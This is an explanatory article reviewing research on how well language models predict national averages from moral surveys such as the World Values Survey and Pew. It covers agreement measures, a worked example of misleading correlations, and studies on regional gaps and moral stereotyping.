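# How well language models predict the moral judgments of particular cultural communities

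## The question, the surveys and how agreement is measured

Language models are computer programs that learn from large collections of text how to continue a passage or answer a question. Much of that text is about how people should behave, and people's views on this depend partly on where they live. In 2025, 5% of adults in Sweden told pollsters that homosexuality is morally unacceptable, compared with 96% in Nigeria. Researchers want to know whether models have learned such differences and can predict how members of a named community will judge a named act.

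A community here is a group whose members share moral expectations, such as a congregation or a village. International surveys sample countries, so most studies use a country to represent a community. Ramezani and Xu (2023) did this in *Knowledge of cultural moral norms in large language models*, an early test across 55 countries, and acknowledged that it misses the different cultures within each country. The usual target for prediction is the country average, which is the mean answer of a country's respondents to one question. Researchers use the term "cultural alignment" for the closeness of a model's answers to those of a named population, however they measure it. A country average contains less than a community's moral code, which consists of the standards its members hold one another to, the exceptions to those standards and the reasons given for them.

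Much of the interest comes from a suspicion that training text may over-represent societies that are Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, which psychologists call WEIRD. The term drew attention to a sampling bias in psychological research, where such societies supply far more than their share of participants, as Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?* Only around 7% of the training corpus of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that Ramezani and Xu tested, was in a language other than English. A model trained on such text might predict moral judgments well for Canada and badly for Kenya, or present Canadian opinion as everybody's.

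### Three tasks that studies often run together

Suppose a researcher wants to find out what a model has learned about Egyptian views of divorce. She could ask whether divorce is justifiable without mentioning Egypt, which would give her the model's default answer. She could tell the model to answer as if it were a person from Egypt, which is a persona prompt. Or she could ask it to predict how people in Egypt would answer, which is a forecast prompt.

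Only the forecast can be checked against a survey for a right answer. A model's default answer may resemble Egyptian or Danish opinion, which is interesting to know, but if the prompt doesn't mention Egypt, an answer that differs from Egyptian opinion is not a mistake about Egypt. The persona prompt is harder to score because it asks for one person's reply, and Egyptians differ among themselves. It is unclear whether a model should give the typical answer every time or vary its answers as real people would. A Norwegian anthropologist with years of fieldwork in Cairo might see nothing wrong with an act, predict local opinion of it accurately, and be very poor at playing the part of a Cairo shopkeeper, without being inconsistent.

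Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, illustrate the distinction with the question of whether a 20-year-old American woman is old enough to drive. A model can play her, reply to her or talk about her, and the answer should be the same each time because it is a matter of fact. For questions about values, the answers may differ. They found all three framings in earlier work, often with no sign that anyone had thought the choice important. They also tried a prompt that mentions only that the user comes from a certain country, without asking the model to use that information. Whether the model should then change its answer is a question of manners and honesty as much as accuracy, and they leave it open.

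Some prompts can be read either as an instruction to play a citizen of a country or as an instruction to predict what a citizen would say. In *Cultural Fidelity in Large-Language Models*, for example, Kazemi, Gerhardt and colleagues (2024) instructed OpenAI's GPT-4 models to respond as if answering a survey "for a citizen of" a given country.

Ramezani and Xu worked with older models that are poor at following instructions, and in most of their tests they compared the probabilities of sentences instead of asking a question. For example, they compared the probability the model assigned to "In Egypt getting a divorce is always justifiable" with the probability of the same sentence ending in "never justifiable". They took the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities and averaged it over five such pairs of endings to get the model's moral score for that country and act. It is hard to say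 which task this is, because the sentence could be a report of Egyptian opinion or a verdict on divorces that take place in Egypt. They also tried a version starting "People in Egypt believe", which is much closer to a forecast, and got no better results.

### The World Values Survey

The most common measure is the World Values Survey (WVS), an academic project that has surveyed national samples in repeated waves since 1981. In its ethics section, respondents rate 19 acts on a scale from 1 ("never justifiable") to 10 ("always justifiable"). Five are forms of dishonesty: claiming benefits without entitlement, dodging a fare, stealing, cheating on taxes and accepting a bribe. Eight concern sex, family and the ending of life: homosexuality, prostitution, abortion, divorce, sex before marriage, casual sex, suicide and euthanasia. The remaining six are a man beating his wife, parents beating children,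 violence against other people, terrorism, political violence and the death penalty.

The questions name each act without giving circumstances, so a respondent who thinks abortion is justifiable only after a rape has to express that view as a single number. Machine-learning researchers usually rescale the answers from the ten-point scale to run from −1 to 1, converting an answer x to (x − 5.5) / 4.5.

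The latest complete wave of the World Values Survey is the seventh. *Joint EVS/WVS 2017-2022 Dataset*, from the German social-science archive GESIS, lists 97,220 respondents in 66 countries and territories. The survey's sampling rules require an effective sample of 1,200 in countries of more than two million people, 1,000 in smaller countries, and at least 1,500 in large, diverse ones such as China or Brazil. Ramezani and Xu, and later Mohammadi and colleagues, report 55 countries, probably because they used earlier releases of the data. The organisers kept adding countries for years, and the last update, in April 2024, added India and Uzbekistan, according to the European Values Study's *New dataset versions*.

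Because of the long collection period, comparing two countries can also mean comparing different years. American respondents answered in the spring of 2017 and Indian respondents in the summer of 2023, about six years later. Translation also adds differences. Kazemi and colleagues had native speakers check the questionnaires against the English version, and the Mandarin item about a man beating his wife was missing the words "for a man".

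The eighth wave of the World Values Survey (WVS) began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the project page at the University of Michigan's Center for Political Studies. Wedgwood and colleagues, writing in 2026, still used wave 7 as the most recent available.

### Pew's questions about moral acceptability

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, offers a coarser choice of answers. Its interviewers ask people whether they personally believe an act is morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. In 2013 they asked about eight acts: using contraceptives, divorce, abortion, homosexuality, drinking alcohol, extramarital affairs, gambling and sex between unmarried adults.

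Pew Research Center's *Spring 2013 Survey* (2013) gives 37,653 respondents in 39 countries, or about 965 per country, and Pew added India the following winter. In the machine-learning literature, both Ramezani and Xu and Mohammadi and colleagues understate the survey's size, describing it as 100 people per country, questioned in English. The 100 may well come from the published results tables, where every row of percentages ends in a total of 100. Pew Research Center's *About the 2013 Spring Pew Global Attitudes Survey* explains that interviewers reached national samples by telephone and face to face, which would be hard to do in English alone in places like Senegal and Bolivia. The error in size matters when judging how precise the survey is, because a simple random sample of 100 people estimates a percentage to within about ten points either way, and a sample of 965 to within about three.

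*Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, March 2026) reports a much newer round of the Pew survey. Interviewers questioned 28,333 adults in 24 countries in early 2025, and a separate panel of 8,937 Americans answered the same items in May. This round covered nine acts, adding marijuana and pornography and dropping sex between unmarried adults. Some opinions had changed a lot since 2013. The share of Kenyans calling divorce morally unacceptable fell from 59% to 30%, while in India it rose from 53% to 65%. Most published comparisons with Pew use the 2013 figures, so a model that correctly predicted present-day Kenyan views on divorce would look badly wrong in them.

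Ramezani and Xu convert Pew's three answer options to a scale from −1 (unacceptable) to 1 (acceptable). This puts "not a moral issue" in the middle, as if it were a moral judgment between the other two. In Pew Research Center's *Morality Interactive Topline Results* (2014), 43% of French respondents called divorce acceptable, 5% unacceptable and 52% not a moral issue. In Brazil, 62% called it acceptable, 24% unacceptable and 10% not a moral issue. If every answer other than acceptable or unacceptable counts as zero, both countries score 0.38, even though far more Brazilians condemned divorce and half of the French respondents did not see it as a moral question.

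Researchers also have to decide how to treat missing answers. The WVS files record "don't know" and refusals as negative codes. Mohammadi and colleagues replaced these with 0 before averaging, reasoning that zeros would not change the averages. But the scale starts at 1 ("never justifiable"), so each zero counts as an even stricter answer. If a tenth of a country's respondents don't answer a question and the rest average 5, the recorded average is 4.5, which makes the country look stricter than its respondents' actual answers.

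### Questionnaires about values, and described situations

Other researchers use instruments that ask about general values instead of particular acts. Wedgwood and colleagues mention tests built on Hofstede's cultural dimensions, which score countries on traits such as individualism. They also mention the Inglehart–Welzel map, which reduces survey answers to two axes, traditional versus secular values and survival versus self-expression. Moral-foundations questionnaires ask how much weight people give to considerations such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These instruments measure moral judgments only indirectly, so a model could place Poland correctly on the map and still mispredict what Poles think of tax evasion.

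In the most concrete surveys, people rate a behaviour in a described setting. These ratings capture distinctions that general value scores don't, such as that laughing is fine at a party but out of place at a funeral. The largest collection is the Global Study of Everyday Norms, the benchmark used in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026). The study combines 15 everyday behaviours, including kissing, flirting, talking and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies answered in a local language, rating how appropriate the behaviour was on a six-point scale from −2.5 to +2.5.

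The samples are not nationally representative. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. Each society's average for a scenario rests on a median of 54 ratings, compared with a thousand or more people in the WVS and Pew surveys. In defense of the samples, Eriksson and colleagues report that three value measures from the same respondents correlate across societies at 0.73 to 0.85 with their counterparts in nationally representative data. They also report that averages for the students alone are almost identical to those for the full samples, with a correlation of 0.98. This second check shows only that the students resemble the other participants, who were also volunteers. It is also unclear whether the scenarios all concern morality, since people may find reading a newspaper in the wrong place odd or inconsiderate without thinking it immoral.

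The WVS and Pew record private opinion. Their interviewers ask what respondents themselves think, not what their neighbours would hold against someone.

### Measures of agreement

Call the survey average for one country and one question s, and the model's answer for the same country and question m, with both on the same scale. With N such pairs, the simplest measure is the mean absolute error:

mean absolute error = Σ |m − s| / N

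On a scale from −1 to 1, an error of 0.10 means the model is off by an average of one twentieth of the scale's length. Eriksson and colleagues also report the plain average of m − s, which they call the level offset. It is negative when the model is stricter than the respondents. In part of their analysis, they subtract each society's offset before computing the error, so the remaining error is in the pattern of judgments rather than their overall level.

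Kazemi and colleagues instead count an answer as an error if it differs from the survey figure by at least 50% of that figure, and report the percentage of questions with errors. On a ten-point scale, a model that answers 3 when the survey average is 2 therefore fails, while one that answers 5 when the average is 8 passes, though it is three times as far off. If the same scale were numbered from the other end, the first answer would be 8 and the average 9, and the model would pass.

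Most studies report a correlation:

r = Σ (m − m̄)(s − s̄) / √[ Σ (m − m̄)² × Σ (s − s̄)² ]

Here m̄ and s̄ are the averages of the model's and the survey's figures over the pairs included in the sums. The value of r ranges from −1 to 1. It does not depend on the level or spread of the figures, so adding 0.3 to every model answer, or halving them all, does not change r. Its meaning depends on which pairs are included.

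A pooled correlation takes every country and question together. Ramezani and Xu computed theirs over 1,028 country-act pairs from the WVS, which covers 55 countries and 19 acts with a few gaps. A within-country correlation uses all the questions for one country and is high when the model ranks the acts as that country's people do. An across-country correlation uses one question for all the countries and is high when the model orders the countries correctly from strictest to most lenient on that question. Researchers average the within-country figures over countries, or the across-country figures over questions.

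Since correlation ignores spread, it needs a companion. For one question, compression is the standard deviation of the model's answers over countries divided by the standard deviation of the survey averages over the same countries:

compression = SD(m over countries) / SD(s over countries)

Below 1, the model makes countries too alike. At 0 it gives every country the same answer, and above 1 it exaggerates the differences.

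Sampling noise distorts both country-level measures. If only fifty people rate a scenario in each society, some of the spread between societies is due to chance, which no model can predict. The across-country correlation therefore comes out too low, and the survey's spread too large. To correct the correlation, Eriksson and colleagues estimate the reliability of the survey averages by splitting each society's respondents into two halves and measuring how well the halves agree. They estimate a similar reliability for the model's repeated answers, then divide the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities. For the compression ratio, they estimate the survey's true spread from the variation the two halves share.

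The comparisons so far use averages, which can misrepresent how individuals answered. One example is the first of the WVS's 19 items, on claiming benefits without entitlement. IHSN's *Justifiable*, an entry in the International Household Survey Network's data catalogue, gives the figures for the United States. Of 2,596 respondents, 1,370 chose 1 ("never justifiable") and 64 chose "always justifiable". The unweighted mean of those who answered is about 2.5, although more than half of them chose 1.

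Some researchers therefore measure the distance between whole distributions. Let p be the share of people choosing an option, and q the share of the model's answers that fall on it. For options with no natural order, Wedgwood and colleagues use the total variation distance:

total variation = ½ Σ |p − q|

It is 0 when the two distributions match and 1 when they have no option in common. For ordered scales they use the normalised Wasserstein distance, which also takes account of how far apart the options lie. With k options, and with P and Q as the shares choosing a given option or any lower one, it is

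Wasserstein = Σ |P − Q| / (k − 1)

with the sum running over every option but the last. If all respondents choose 5 on a ten-point scale and the model always answers 6, the total variation distance is 1, the worst possible. The Wasserstein distance is only one ninth.

The choice between comparing averages and comparing distributions can change which answer looks better. Suppose a model always gives the same reply to the American benefits question. A reply of 3 misses the mean by about 0.5 and a reply of 1 misses it by about 1.5, so 3 has the smaller mean error. But 1 has the smaller Wasserstein distance, at 0.17 against 0.21, because most Americans in the sample chose 1. Neither reply can bring the distance to zero, because people in the sample gave different answers. Partly for that reason, Wedgwood and colleagues concentrate on changes in distance. Their measure, directional alignment,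 is the model's distance from a country's answers under a plain English prompt minus its distance when the prompt names the country. A positive figure means that naming the country brought the model closer to that country's answers.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. Three countries have rated three acts on the scale from −1 to 1, and a model has predicted the average ratings.

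| Act | Source | Country A | Country B | Country C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Survey | −0.9 | −0.8 | −0.7 |
| X | Model | −0.75 | −0.8 | −0.85 |
| Y | Survey | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Y | Model | 0.05 | 0 | −0.05 |
| Z | Survey | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Z | Model | 0.75 | 0.7 | 0.65 |

The model appears to do very well, with a mean absolute error of 0.10 and a pooled correlation over the nine pairs of 3.35 / √(3.44 × 3.395), or 0.98. Within each country the correlation is exactly 1, because the model's figures are the survey's plus 0.15 for country A, the same as the survey's for B, and the survey's minus 0.15 for C. Subtracting each country's level offset removes the error entirely.

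Across each row, A is the strictest country in the survey and C the most lenient, but the model reverses them. Each of the three across-country correlations is −1, the lowest possible value. The model also understates how much the countries differ. Its answers have a standard deviation of 0.05 across countries, against 0.10 for the survey's, so compression is 0.5.

The pooled figure doesn't show this because nearly all the variation in the survey is between acts. Differences between acts account for 3.38 of the 3.44 total squared deviations, and differences between countries account for the other 0.06. A forecaster who didn't know which countries are stricter and gave every country the same three answers, −0.8, 0 and 0.7, would get a pooled correlation of 0.99 and a mean absolute error of 0.07, beating the model on both.

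Real countries are also harder to rank than A, B and C, because a country can be strict on one act and lenient on another. In Pew's 2013 data, 91% of Egyptians called gambling morally unacceptable, compared with 24% of Americans, while 7% of Egyptians and 22% of Americans said the same of divorce. A model that had learned only that Egypt is more conservative than the United States would rank the two countries correctly on gambling but wrongly on divorce.

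In real surveys, countries usually account for more of the variation than they do in the invented one, and how much more depends on the acts listed. In the 2025 table that Evans and colleagues published, slightly under half of the variation in the share answering "morally unacceptable" lies between the nine acts, and the rest lies between countries within each act. Using each act's international average as the prediction for all 25 countries would give a pooled correlation of 0.68. A correlation of 0.90, which does occur in published work on moral surveys, is less impressive compared with that baseline than with zero.

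## Forecasts of national averages in moral surveys

The first researchers to compare language models with moral surveys used word probabilities, because the models of the time often couldn't follow instructions. Arora, Kaffee and Augenstein applied this method to multilingual models in *Probing pre-trained language models for cross-cultural differences in values* (2023). According to Ramezani and Xu's summary, the models' scores in 13 languages did not correlate with the values of the countries where people speak those languages.

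The study's design may have hidden some of what the models had learned. A question in Spanish could come from Spain or Peru, so the language alone doesn't show which country's answers to predict. Arora and colleagues also averaged each country's answers over a whole category of questions, such as ethical values. A country that condemns gambling and accepts divorce then gets a middling score, as does a country with the opposite views.

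### Early tests with named countries

Ramezani and Xu looked at single acts in named countries, using models trained almost entirely on English. For GPT-2 and GPT-3, they compared the probabilities of opposite endings, as in the divorce example above. They used another method for Sentence-BERT, which converts a phrase into a list of numbers and does not generate text. Schramowski and colleagues had found a direction in the space of those numbers that runs from wrong to right, and Ramezani and Xu measured how far along it a phrase like "getting a divorce in Egypt" falls. They also gave GPT-3 multiple-choice questions with three options, asked each question five times and averaged the answers.

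| Model and method | Pooled correlation, WVS | Pooled correlation, Pew 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, word probabilities | 0.207 | 0.468 |
| GPT-3, word probabilities | 0.411 | 0.503 |
| GPT-3, multiple choice | 0.352 | 0.657 |

GPT-3's scores had the best correlation with the World Values Survey (WVS) averages, but it was still low, at 0.411, which means they account for about 17% of the variation in those averages. On a set of 100 moral ratings by English speakers, the model's scores correlated with the human ones at 0.85. Ramezani and Xu conclude that the models captured English-speaking norms much more accurately than those of other cultures. As they note, the comparison somewhat favours English, because the English set contains statements nearly everyone accepts, such as that you should not kill people, while the surveys ask about divorce and abortion.

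Comparing countries within the surveys avoids that problem. The models' scores matched the survey better for rich Western countries than for the rest. By continent, the models did better on Europe, North America and Oceania than on Africa, Asia and South America.

Compared with the survey, GPT-3 also overstated how acceptable abortion, euthanasia, suicide and casual sex are in countries outside the rich West. It understated how acceptable homosexuality, divorce and sex before marriage are in the rich West. On sex and family, then, these errors mostly understate the difference between the two groups. GPT-3 also overstated how acceptable people outside the rich West find political violence, wife-beating and the beating of children, which fits this pattern less neatly. Ramezani and Xu suggest that a model may learn to treat political violence as normal in these countries because English text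 so often mentions it in connection with them.

A model might also score well because it has memorised the published results. GPT-3 could reproduce sentences from Pew's website, so its training text evidently included the page, but the country scores and rankings it generated differed from Pew's. Memorisation is a greater concern for later models, which were trained on more text from more years that could have included the 2013 tables. Pew's 2025 round, published in March 2026, would be a cleaner test for any model trained before its publication.

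Ramezani and Xu then tried fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on a small set of chosen examples, here the survey ratings. Predictions across countries improved, but estimates of the English speakers' norms became less accurate. It isn't clear how much that loss matters, because the English ratings came from 234 people recruited through Amazon's crowdwork site, about half of them in North America and Europe, and there is no special reason to treat their ratings as correct. Still, someone who wanted one model for both purposes would have to compromise.

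### EvalMORAAL and the correlation of 0.90

Later models produced much higher figures on the same two surveys. *EvalMORAAL* (Mohammadi, Giachanou and Bagheri, 2025) tested 20 models released between 2020 and 2025 on 19 acts in 55 countries from the WVS and eight acts in 39 countries from Pew's 2013 survey.

Their prompt casts the model as "a moral philosopher analyzing cultural values" and asks it to recall the main social norms about the act in the named country, reason about whether the act is morally acceptable in that culture, and then give a score from −1 to 1. The researchers collected five replies to each prompt and averaged the scores. This is close to a forecast prompt, except that it asks about a culture's norms, while survey respondents gave their own opinions. In a country where many people privately reject an official norm, an accurate answer to the prompt would be a poor forecast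 of the survey.

| Model | Pooled correlation, WVS | Pooled correlation, Pew 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.903 | 0.887 |
| GPT-4o | 0.890 | 0.880 |
| GPT-4 | 0.847 | 0.820 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.750 | 0.879 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.704 | 0.668 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.696 | 0.872 |
| o1-mini | 0.666 | 0.839 |

The headline correlation of about 0.90 applies only to the top three models, and Gemini Pro ranks third at 0.886. The average across all 20 models on the WVS is 0.77.

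OpenAI's o1-mini, which was trained to work through problems at length before answering, came last on the WVS but eighth of 20 on Pew. Mohammadi and colleagues take the WVS result as a sign that tests of reasoning and tests of agreement with surveys may measure different abilities. That may be true, but o1-mini's results are weak evidence for it, because whatever lowered its WVS score seems to have affected several ordinary models too. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small general-purpose model, came 18th on the WVS and fourth on Pew. Across the 20 models, scores on the two surveys correlate at only 0.38, so a model's rank on one list of acts is a poor guide to its rank on another.

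The researchers also scored the models by word probabilities, as Ramezani and Xu had done. Asking for a number after brief reasoning gave a higher correlation than this method for every model, by an average of 0.098 on the WVS and 0.168 on Pew. The difference was largest for the smaller models.

### Errors that a high correlation leaves in place

Forecasts can correlate highly with the national averages without being close to them. For the three best models, the mean absolute error over the 19 WVS acts is about 0.28 on the scale from −1 to 1, or roughly 1.2 points on the survey's original ten-point scale. Cheating on taxes had the smallest error, at 0.18, and political violence the largest, at 0.41.

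Terrorism and wife-beating were also among the acts the models predicted worst, with errors of about 0.37 even for the best models. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute the trouble with violence to strong cultural variation and to assumptions in the training text. Their other figures suggest a simpler explanation, that the models predicted harsher condemnation than the survey averages show. The models' average score was −0.91 for terrorism and −0.87 for wife-beating on a scale that stops at −1. The respondents could not have been much harsher than that, so most of the error must come from models overstating the condemnation.

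Some of that apparent leniency comes from how EvalMORAAL treats missing answers. It counts a "don't know" as 0, the middle of the scale from −1 to 1. If a tenth of a country's respondents don't answer and the rest average −0.9, the recorded average rises to −0.81. Mohammadi and colleagues acknowledge that this pulls averages towards the middle. The same rule may also have produced neutral averages for questions that interviewers never asked in some countries. Ramezani and Xu had data for 1,028 combinations of country and act, whereas EvalMORAAL uses all 1,045, so this may have happened in up to 17 cases. These effects seem too small to explain an error of 0.37, but they make the acts that almost everyone condemns look harder to predict than they are.

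EvalMORAAL also had the models judge one another's reasoning. Models whose explanations received more approval tended to agree better with the WVS, with a correlation of 0.74 across the 20 models. For Pew, the correlation was 0.39, too weak to distinguish from chance. The judging models did not see which country or act an explanation was about, so they could check whether it was coherent but had no good way to check whether it was true of that country.

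### How stable are the figures?

A companion study, *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025), used the same two surveys and found much lower correlations. It scored a wide range of models, mostly by word probabilities, and many of the correlations were near zero or negative. Larger models did not always do better. Gemma, with nine billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), reached 0.440 on the WVS, while Llama 2, with 70 billion, got −0.329. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini did substantially better, but the researchers asked these two outright for a rating and caution against comparing them directly with the rest.

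Several of these papers test the same models but report different scores. Ramezani and Xu found a correlation of 0.468 for GPT-2 Large on Pew, while the companion study, which adapted their method, found −0.256. Llama 3.3 70B scored 0.036 on the WVS in the companion study and 0.661 in EvalMORAAL, although both scores were based on word probabilities.

The methods differ in seemingly minor ways. Ramezani and Xu used the probability of a statement's last token (a word or piece of a word) and reported the prompts that worked best. EvalMORAAL averaged over the tokens and swapped two of the five pairs of moral terms. If choices like these can move a correlation from nothing to 0.66, a low score from word probabilities is weak evidence about what a model has learned. The change of method must also explain some of the jump from GPT-3's 0.41 to Claude 3 Opus's 0.90, although GPT-3.5-turbo's 0.704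 under the new prompt suggests that the models improved as well.

The companion study reports asking GPT-4o for ratings because OpenAI's interface does not give access to the probabilities needed for the word-probability method. EvalMORAAL nevertheless lists a score of 0.795 for GPT-4o under that method. EvalMORAAL's comparison of the two methods depends on this score, but its direct ratings do not.

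### The gap between regions

In EvalMORAAL, the correlation averaged over the 20 models was 0.82 for Western regions and 0.61 for non-Western ones. Results were weakest in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia and the Middle East. This is probably because the models know less about these places, though the correlations alone can't establish that.

The difficulty is that a correlation depends on how widely the true figures vary. Suppose a model's forecasts equal the survey averages plus random errors with a standard deviation of 0.3. In a country that condemns terrorism and widely accepts divorce, the ratings of the acts might have a standard deviation of 0.5. The correlation is then

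0.5 / √(0.5² + 0.3²) = 0.86

In a country where respondents condemn most of the acts on the list, the ratings cluster near the bottom of the scale. If their standard deviation is 0.25, the same errors produce a correlation of 0.64. A gap about as large as EvalMORAAL's could therefore appear between two regions that the model predicts equally well. Comparing absolute errors by region would help show whether the gap comes from larger errors or from less varied ratings. Ramezani and Xu's finding about the rich West has the same weakness because they also compared correlations.

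### What would a forecast that ignored countries score?

In the invented example of countries A, B and C, a model reached a pooled correlation of 0.98 while getting the order of the countries backwards. A real figure of 0.90 would be easier to judge if we knew how well a forecaster could do without knowing anything about individual countries.

Ramezani and Xu come closest to publishing such a baseline. They probed each model with the act alone, without naming a country, as in "getting a divorce is always justifiable", and compared these scores with the survey ratings. This shows whether naming the country helps a particular model. But it is a weak baseline, because the model may rank the acts poorly. A stronger baseline would use each act's actual international average from the survey as the prediction for every country.

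They also report a figure that gives some idea of how hard such a baseline would be to beat. In the WVS, the ratings from European countries correlate at 0.938 with those from North American countries. Using the North American ratings as a forecast for Europe would therefore give a higher correlation than Claude 3 Opus got for the world, without any knowledge of a European country. Forecasting Europe this way is an easier task, though, since Europe and North America are culturally close.

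For Pew, some arithmetic puts a floor under the knowledge a high score requires. In the 2025 data, differences between acts make up about 46% of the variation, and differences between countries on the same act make up the other 54%. Suppose the 2013 data divide in the same way. Let r be the correlation between the model's departures from its own average for each act and the survey's departures from its average, over all countries and acts. Even if the model's averages for the acts were perfect, a pooled correlation of 0.887 would require

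0.887² ≤ 0.46 + 0.54 × r²

which gives r of at least 0.78. On that assumption, Claude 3 Opus had learned a good deal about which countries are stricter.

A model could make these predictions without having learned much about each country. A single number for how conservative a country is would let it predict much of the result, though it would still be misled about cases such as Egyptian views of gambling and divorce. Predicting WVS averages probably requires even less knowledge of each country. The survey covers terrorism and stealing as well as divorce, so differences between acts are likely to explain more of the variation, and a model can get more of its score from knowing that people everywhere think terrorism is worse than divorce.

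*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) compared language models with a simple lookup table based on demographic details, testing how well each predicted individual people's survey answers. On the World Values Survey, every model that had to give a single answer was between 13.9 and 21.8 percentage points less accurate than the table. On the General Social Survey, which covers the United States, the models matched the table at best. Predicting one person's answers is a different task from predicting a national average, and the table has the advantage of being built from survey answers. Still, the table is a very crude method, and the models fell further behind it on the international survey than on the American one.

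### Spread and clusters of countries

Some researchers test whether models reproduce the overall pattern of differences between countries, instead of asking for a forecast for each country. *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* (2024) does this in several ways, including by comparing variances. If countries disagree far more about casual sex than about violence, a model's scores should also vary more from country to country on casual sex. Like the compression ratio, this comparison reveals a fault that correlation misses.

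Another way to compare the model's scores with the survey's is to sort the countries into clusters. Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues describe using an algorithm to group countries with similar lists of moral scores, once with the survey's scores and once with the model's. The adjusted Rand index then measures how closely the two groupings match in which pairs of countries they put together. It is 1 when the groupings are identical and about 0 when they match no better than chance.

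The researchers also tested direct comparisons, using statements that two named countries have similar views of an act. This seems the fairest test of whether a model has learned how countries differ, because the model doesn't have to use a numerical scale the way survey respondents do. But *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards* reports "variable and low performance" across its three methods.

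More recent models still underestimate the differences between countries, at least in everyday matters. In the 90-society study by Eriksson and colleagues, the models' estimates varied about half as much between societies as people's ratings did.

*The Culture Within* (2026) examines models' internal representations, the patterns of numbers a model computes while processing text. It compares the distances between 43 countries in these patterns with the distances between them in the WVS. Across the 903 pairs of countries, the two sets of distances correlate at 0.28 for a Gemma model, 0.34 for a Llama model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. Geographic distance correlates with the survey distances at 0.25, and whether two countries belong to different world regions correlates at 0.28. Gemma's representations therefore match the survey about as closely as a list of world regions does, while Qwen's clearly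 contain more than geography. These figures don't show how well any of the three models would forecast a country's views on divorce, because the survey distances cover values in general rather than the moral items alone, and information inside a model may not affect its answers.

### Moral stereotyping

Zewail, Figueroa, Graham and Atari were much more pessimistic in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in March 2026. They asked about general moral values instead of acts, using a questionnaire that covers care, equality, proportionality (people getting what they deserve), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate statements about each value from 1 to 5.

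*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study in detail. The researchers used answers from 90,802 people in 48 countries, weighted to match each country's population by age and sex. They then asked several versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o how the average person in each country would respond to the same statements. They asked each question ten times and collected 103,680 responses. Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro were given similar tests.

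For each country they compared the model's estimate with the human average on every value. To summarise a country in one number they used the Euclidean distance:

distance = √[ Σ (m − s)² ]

Here m and s are the model's and the survey's averages for one value, and the sum runs over the six values. A model that is half a point too low on all six has a distance of 0.5 × √6, or about 1.2, even though its averages correlate perfectly with the survey's within that country.

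The models overestimated how much moral concern people express in the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. Of the six values, they tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated equality and purity in most countries, especially less Western ones. Their estimates were furthest from the survey averages in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. UMass Amherst's *Aliah Zewail Co-authors New Research on Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a map of GPT-4o's errors that shows the same pattern, with better estimates for Western nations.

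The researchers call this stereotyping and connect it with the human tendency to overrate the good qualities of groups like one's own and underrate the same qualities in outsiders. The model's errors resemble this bias but may have a different cause. A model with little information about Morocco might rely on patterns from the text it has most of, which could produce errors that look much like prejudice.

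English prompts might have caused the problem, so the researchers collected new answers from 4,666 people in nine countries where English is not the main language. They translated the questionnaire into local languages, including Arabic, Spanish and Urdu, and prompted the models in those languages. The models still underestimated the moral values of the non-Western populations.

A fault in the questionnaire could also have explained the result, so the researchers repeated the comparison with one based on a different theory, morality as cooperation. This theory treats morality as a set of solutions to problems of living together, and the questionnaire covers seven of them, including loyalty to family, returning favours and bravery. With data from 63 countries in 29 languages, the largest errors were again for non-Western populations. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on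 one list of values. However, both questionnaires ask people to rate general statements on a scale, so a problem common to such ratings would affect both.

Atari suggested to Dolan that models may estimate moral values more accurately in countries with greater press freedom, such as the Netherlands and Sweden. A free press could produce a fuller public record of what people believe. But both countries are also rich, Western and heavily online, and many of their people write in English. It would be very hard to separate these explanations with only 48 countries.

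The main limitation is that respondents took part online. In many countries, people who answer online questionnaires are better educated and more connected to the rest of the world than their neighbours, and weighting by age and sex can't correct for that. The models had to estimate the average person in Nigeria, but the survey measured Nigerians who answered online, so a correct estimate for the whole population could have counted as an error. The reported errors could therefore be too large or too small. For example, if Nigerians offline care more about purity than those online, the models' true error on purity is larger than the reported one.

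Answering habits may also contribute to the errors. People in some countries agree more readily with survey statements and choose the ends of a scale more often. A model could describe Moroccan morality well and still predict scores that are too low on all six values because it didn't account for how Moroccans use a five-point scale. Its forecast would still be wrong, but that would be less troubling than portraying Moroccans as caring less about right and wrong. Answering habits wouldn't easily explain why the errors differ from value to value.

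### Why one study looks like a success and the other a failure

Different models can't be the main reason the two studies' results differ, because both studies tested GPT-4o. It had correlations of 0.89 and 0.88 in EvalMORAAL but made the errors on the UMass map in the other study.

The difference in measures matters more. EvalMORAAL uses a correlation, which doesn't change if a model's ratings are all too high or too low by the same amount, while the stereotyping study uses a distance that includes this error. EvalMORAAL's best models look less impressive when it reports absolute errors, because they are off by more than a point on a ten-point scale.

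A model's accuracy also depends on the survey items. The WVS asks about acts that range from terrorism to divorce, and most of a model's score comes from ranking them in a sensible order. A questionnaire about moral values has no item as widely condemned as terrorism. Most people everywhere approve of caring for those who suffer and of rewarding those who work hard, so national averages probably fall within a fairly narrow band. Most of what remains to predict is how strongly each country endorses each value, and models seem to predict this least well.

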